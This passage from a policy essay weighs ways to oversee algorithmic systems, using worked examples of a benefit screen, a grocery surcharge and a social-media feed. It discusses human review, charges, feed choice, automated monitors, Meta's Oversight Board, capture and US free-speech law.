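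A large total is a good reason to look at a policy, but a poor guide to how much control people should have over it. The surcharge moves by far the most money but needs the weakest powers, because a regulator can look at the total once a year and order a refund. The benefit screen needs someone who can keep payments going while reviewers check. For the feed, a power helps only if somebody uses it before the election.

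### Human review of each case

The benefit screen is also the best case for an alternative, having a person review every decision that goes against someone. If each of the 100,000 ended renewals takes half an hour to review, the work takes 50,000 hours a year, or about 30 full-time reviewers. At 80,000 dollars each, the reviewers would cost 2.4 million dollars a year, while wronged claimants lose 50 million. Catching one error in 20 would save claimants more than the reviewers cost. Colorado's right to human review covers only people who ask for it, so reviewing every adverse decision would protect far more claimants.

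The same method would be absurd for groceries. Spending one second on each of 2 billion orders would take reviewers about 556,000 hours a year, and they would see only trivial charges of 30 cents.

Even for benefits, the sum depends on whether reviewers catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this effectively, that nobody had properly examined this assumption, and that the evidence suggests it is wrong. He also argues that such policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the human overseer. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on one practical obstacle, that overseers have tight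 schedules and many cases to get through.

Experiments published in 2025 support him. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from software. They were as likely to follow discriminatory software as software designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones, but when the recommendations favoured one race, they chose that race's candidates up to 90% of the time.

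A real recruiter with a career at stake might be more careful than a study participant. An employer could make reviewers record their own opinion before they see the software's output, though this would take more time. Reviewers might also do better with a table of results for 1,000 candidates than with one pair of CVs at a time.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This moves responsibility from a junior reviewer to the people who run the institution. The experiments show that individuals often judge single recommendations badly, but they don't show that a board would judge totals well.

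### Charges, a choice of feeds and automated monitors

Economists might prefer to make operators pay for the harm they cause. A charge lets each operator find the cheapest way to reduce that harm, and officials don't need to understand the software. Suppose the agency had to pay 5,000 dollars for every benefit it wrongly ended. Raising the benefit screen's cut-off from 70 to 80 would save it 30 million dollars in charges, but would also renew 20,000 more benefits for people who don't qualify. The agency would save money overall if each of those renewals cost it less than 1,500 dollars, and it could work this out without needing anyone's permission.

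The charge works only if somebody finds the errors. If only one wronged claimant in 20 comes forward, the agency would have to pay 100,000 dollars for each proven case to have the same incentive, unless an auditor estimated the total from a random sample. A public agency would also pay with taxpayers' money, so the charge may not worry its managers much.

For groceries, the effect of a charge depends on what it covers. In the earlier example, the surcharge brought in 600 million dollars but cost the company 40 million in lost orders, so it gained 560 million. A charge equal to the net loss to society, 43 million dollars, would leave the company with a gain of 517 million, so it would still have reason to continue. A charge equal to what customers paid would end the surcharge, but setting one would mean deciding that the company may not raise its prices this way.

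Charges are least useful for the feed. Nobody could prove a shift of 0.2 percentage points in court, and even if someone could, a rich owner might gladly pay the charge to influence an election.

A better alternative for the feed is to let users choose who ranks it, so that neither the company nor an official controls what everyone reads. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed, because its apps kept returning them to the default.

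Such rights matter little if few people use them. If 5% of the invented company's users switched to another ranking, the new default could still move the margin by 38,000 votes, down from 40,000. Even if users divided evenly among ten rankings, the danger would shrink only if the ten didn't all favor the same side. Gauthier and colleagues' finding on X is also discouraging, since people who switched off the algorithm kept the accounts they already followed. Choice still deserves support because it doesn't require an official to say what a good feed looks like.

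Automated monitors can keep up with a company that changes its ranking several times a day, while a committee may meet once a month. American stock exchanges already use a similar system, which stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, a threshold that people chose. Similar software could pause the benefit screen within minutes if the share of endings among people with casual jobs suddenly doubled. This fits Engin and colleagues' reply about AI that oversees AI. They want machines to do the monitoring that people can't do at this speed, as long as people make the judgements and answer for them.

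A monitor can have the same faults as the system it monitors. If the agency trained both the screen and its monitor on the same flawed records, both would miss the same mistakes, so someone still has to check a random sample by hand.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Few institutions have tried to supervise a large platform's policies from outside. The best-known is the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta created and funds. Meta must follow the board's decisions about particular posts but can reject its advice about policies. In *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta commits to responding publicly to that advice within 60 days.

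Paolo Carozza, a law professor and co-chair of the Board, reached a conclusion much like Douek's. He told Platformer, in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that decisions on single posts mean very much. They matter when the Board can connect them to wider problems. In its first five years the Board published more than 200 decisions, some of which took most of a year, while Meta removed millions of items a day.

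Published figures for how much of the Oversight Board's advice Meta has followed include recommendations that Meta has not fully carried out. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* puts 74% of 317 recommendations since 2021 in the successful group, but this includes recommendations still in progress and others that Meta says describe work it already does. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives 80% of 326, including recommendations Meta has only agreed to explore. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* lists seven grades of progress, and only one of them means that published information shows full implementation.

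A breakdown by subject is more revealing. An appendix that Meta published for the second half of 2025 sorts 89 recommendations by subject and current status:

| Subject | Recommendations | Complete | Share complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Enforcement | 30 | 7 | 23% |
| Policy | 43 | 6 | 14% |

Some of the policy recommendations may be newer, so the gap could narrow. But it may well last, because publishing an explanation costs a company much less than changing a rule.

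The Board has had the least influence when Meta has changed a whole policy quickly. In January 2025 the company ended fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech, which surprised the Board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. The Board can give a general opinion on a policy only if Meta asks for one, so it used four hate speech cases it already had open. It then recommended that Meta find out how the new rules might harm LGBTQ people, among others, and take steps to prevent this. Meta first responded in June 2025, and almost a year later it still listed these recommendations as "assessing feasibility". The new rules had been in force the whole time.

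Meta did ask the Oversight Board for an opinion on Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that the Board set out criteria for leaving countries out or delaying the launch, for example where there is armed conflict or a major election is coming. It did not tell Meta to stop. This is close to approval of a whole policy, except that Meta could ignore the advice. In June, Meta said it would follow the advice "in part", and by September the Oversight Board (2026) was responding to news that Meta would begin tests in 16 Latin American countries. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the Board is also reviewing, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

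The Oversight Board's lack of power matters most during elections. In a statement on 20 October, the Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing activists' accounts before the American midterm elections and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election there. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election work succeeds. Meta reports how many accounts it removes and how many adverts it stores, but the Board says Meta still publishes no measure of whether its enforcement works. The Board also warned that wrongful removals before an election can do irreversible damage.

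This record is fairly good evidence that an adviser can make a company explain itself better, but weak evidence about stronger powers, because the Board has never been able to cap, suspend or end a policy. The European Commission, by contrast, could threaten to suspend TikTok's reward scheme, and TikTok withdrew it within months.

### Signing without understanding

Officials may approve what they don't understand. Engin and colleagues give the example of Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold. Banks had to disclose their internal risk models, but regulators lacked the technical skill to check whether the models did what the banks claimed, as became clear in the 2008 financial crisis. A minister who signs off on a benefit screen may understand it even less than those regulators understood the banks' models.

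It helps if the minister approves a result rather than a model, because she can set a limit on wrongful endings without reading the code. Reviewers can then check 1,000 ended renewals at random, and if 10% were wrong, their estimate will usually be within two percentage points of the true rate. Similarly, the grocery service's regulator can read the accounts. This approach works less well for the feed, because no result is available in time and officials would have to rely on counts of the posts the company replaced.

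### Capture

The people with authority may also come to serve the operator. Meta's Oversight Board depends on Meta for funding, and Kate Klonick told Platformer that this "limits their willingness to push back". Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that the company had considered abandoning the Board. In May 2026 Meta then provided another $13 million to fund it through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. A public agency that supervises its own screen has the same problem, since it would have to publish its own mistakes.

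Lawmakers could fund the authority through a levy on all large operators, appoint its members for fixed terms, and have a separate auditor, such as the Government Accountability Office, collect the figures. Operators could still capture the authority, and a captured authority can be worse than none if its approval protects a company from criticism. Approval should therefore not protect an operator from lawsuits.

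### Stopping a system that helps

Officials may also stop a policy that does more good than harm. Let q be the probability that the policy is harmful, H the harm per day that nobody can repair if it continues, and B the benefit per day that people lose for good if officials wrongly stop it. Suspension makes sense only if

q > B ÷ (B + H).

Suppose the screen has been making 10,000 errors a year, caseworkers would make 15,000, and officials fear that an update has doubled the screen's errors to 20,000. Going back to caseworkers would prevent about 14 wrongful endings a day if the officials are right, and add about 14 a day if the screen is still making only 10,000 errors. They should suspend the screen only if they think it is more likely than not that its errors have doubled.

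But they would do better to keep the screen and suspend only its power to end payments. In a normal month it ends about 8,300 benefits, of which 7,500 belong to people who no longer qualify. If a benefit is worth 500 dollars a month, paying those people for one more month costs 3.75 million dollars. Some 830 people who do qualify would keep their income while reviewers check the files. If each of them would otherwise have lost 5,000 dollars, this saves them about 4.2 million dollars.

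An agency that has dismissed all its caseworkers may be unable to switch the screen off. Engin and colleagues warn that a system built into a public service can take choices away from later governments in this way. A minister should therefore require a tested fallback before approving the screen.

### Ranking as speech

The most serious objection to authority over a feed is that it would let the government influence what people read. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Supporters of the laws believed the platforms were silencing conservatives. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not looked at everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform that compiles a feed by its own content standards is making expressive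 choices, much as a newspaper does when it selects articles. A state may not interfere with those choices to create the balance of opinions it prefers.

The ruling makes it very hard to defend having a government body approve a feed's objective in the United States. The same is probably true of any order to restore an old ranking because the new one helps one party. Klonick thinks it is bad for either governments or billionaires to control speech. A private board avoids the constitutional problem, but the only large example has had little power over whole policies.

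Courts may uphold some weaker powers because they don't depend on what a post says. Lawmakers could require the company to keep a record of ranking changes and name the person who approved each one. A freeze on ranking changes before an election would treat every party alike, but a court might still see it as interference with editing. EU courts apply different rules on free expression, and the European Commission has already gone further with TikTok.

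The majority of the justices did not decide how the constitution treats a feed that responds only to what users do, without applying the company's own content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when the owners hand the judgement to an AI system. If courts decide that such feeds have less protection, lawmakers will be freer to regulate the invented company as long as nobody there decides what the feed should favour. A law that made a named director approve the ranking could then strengthen the company's claim that the ranking is speech.
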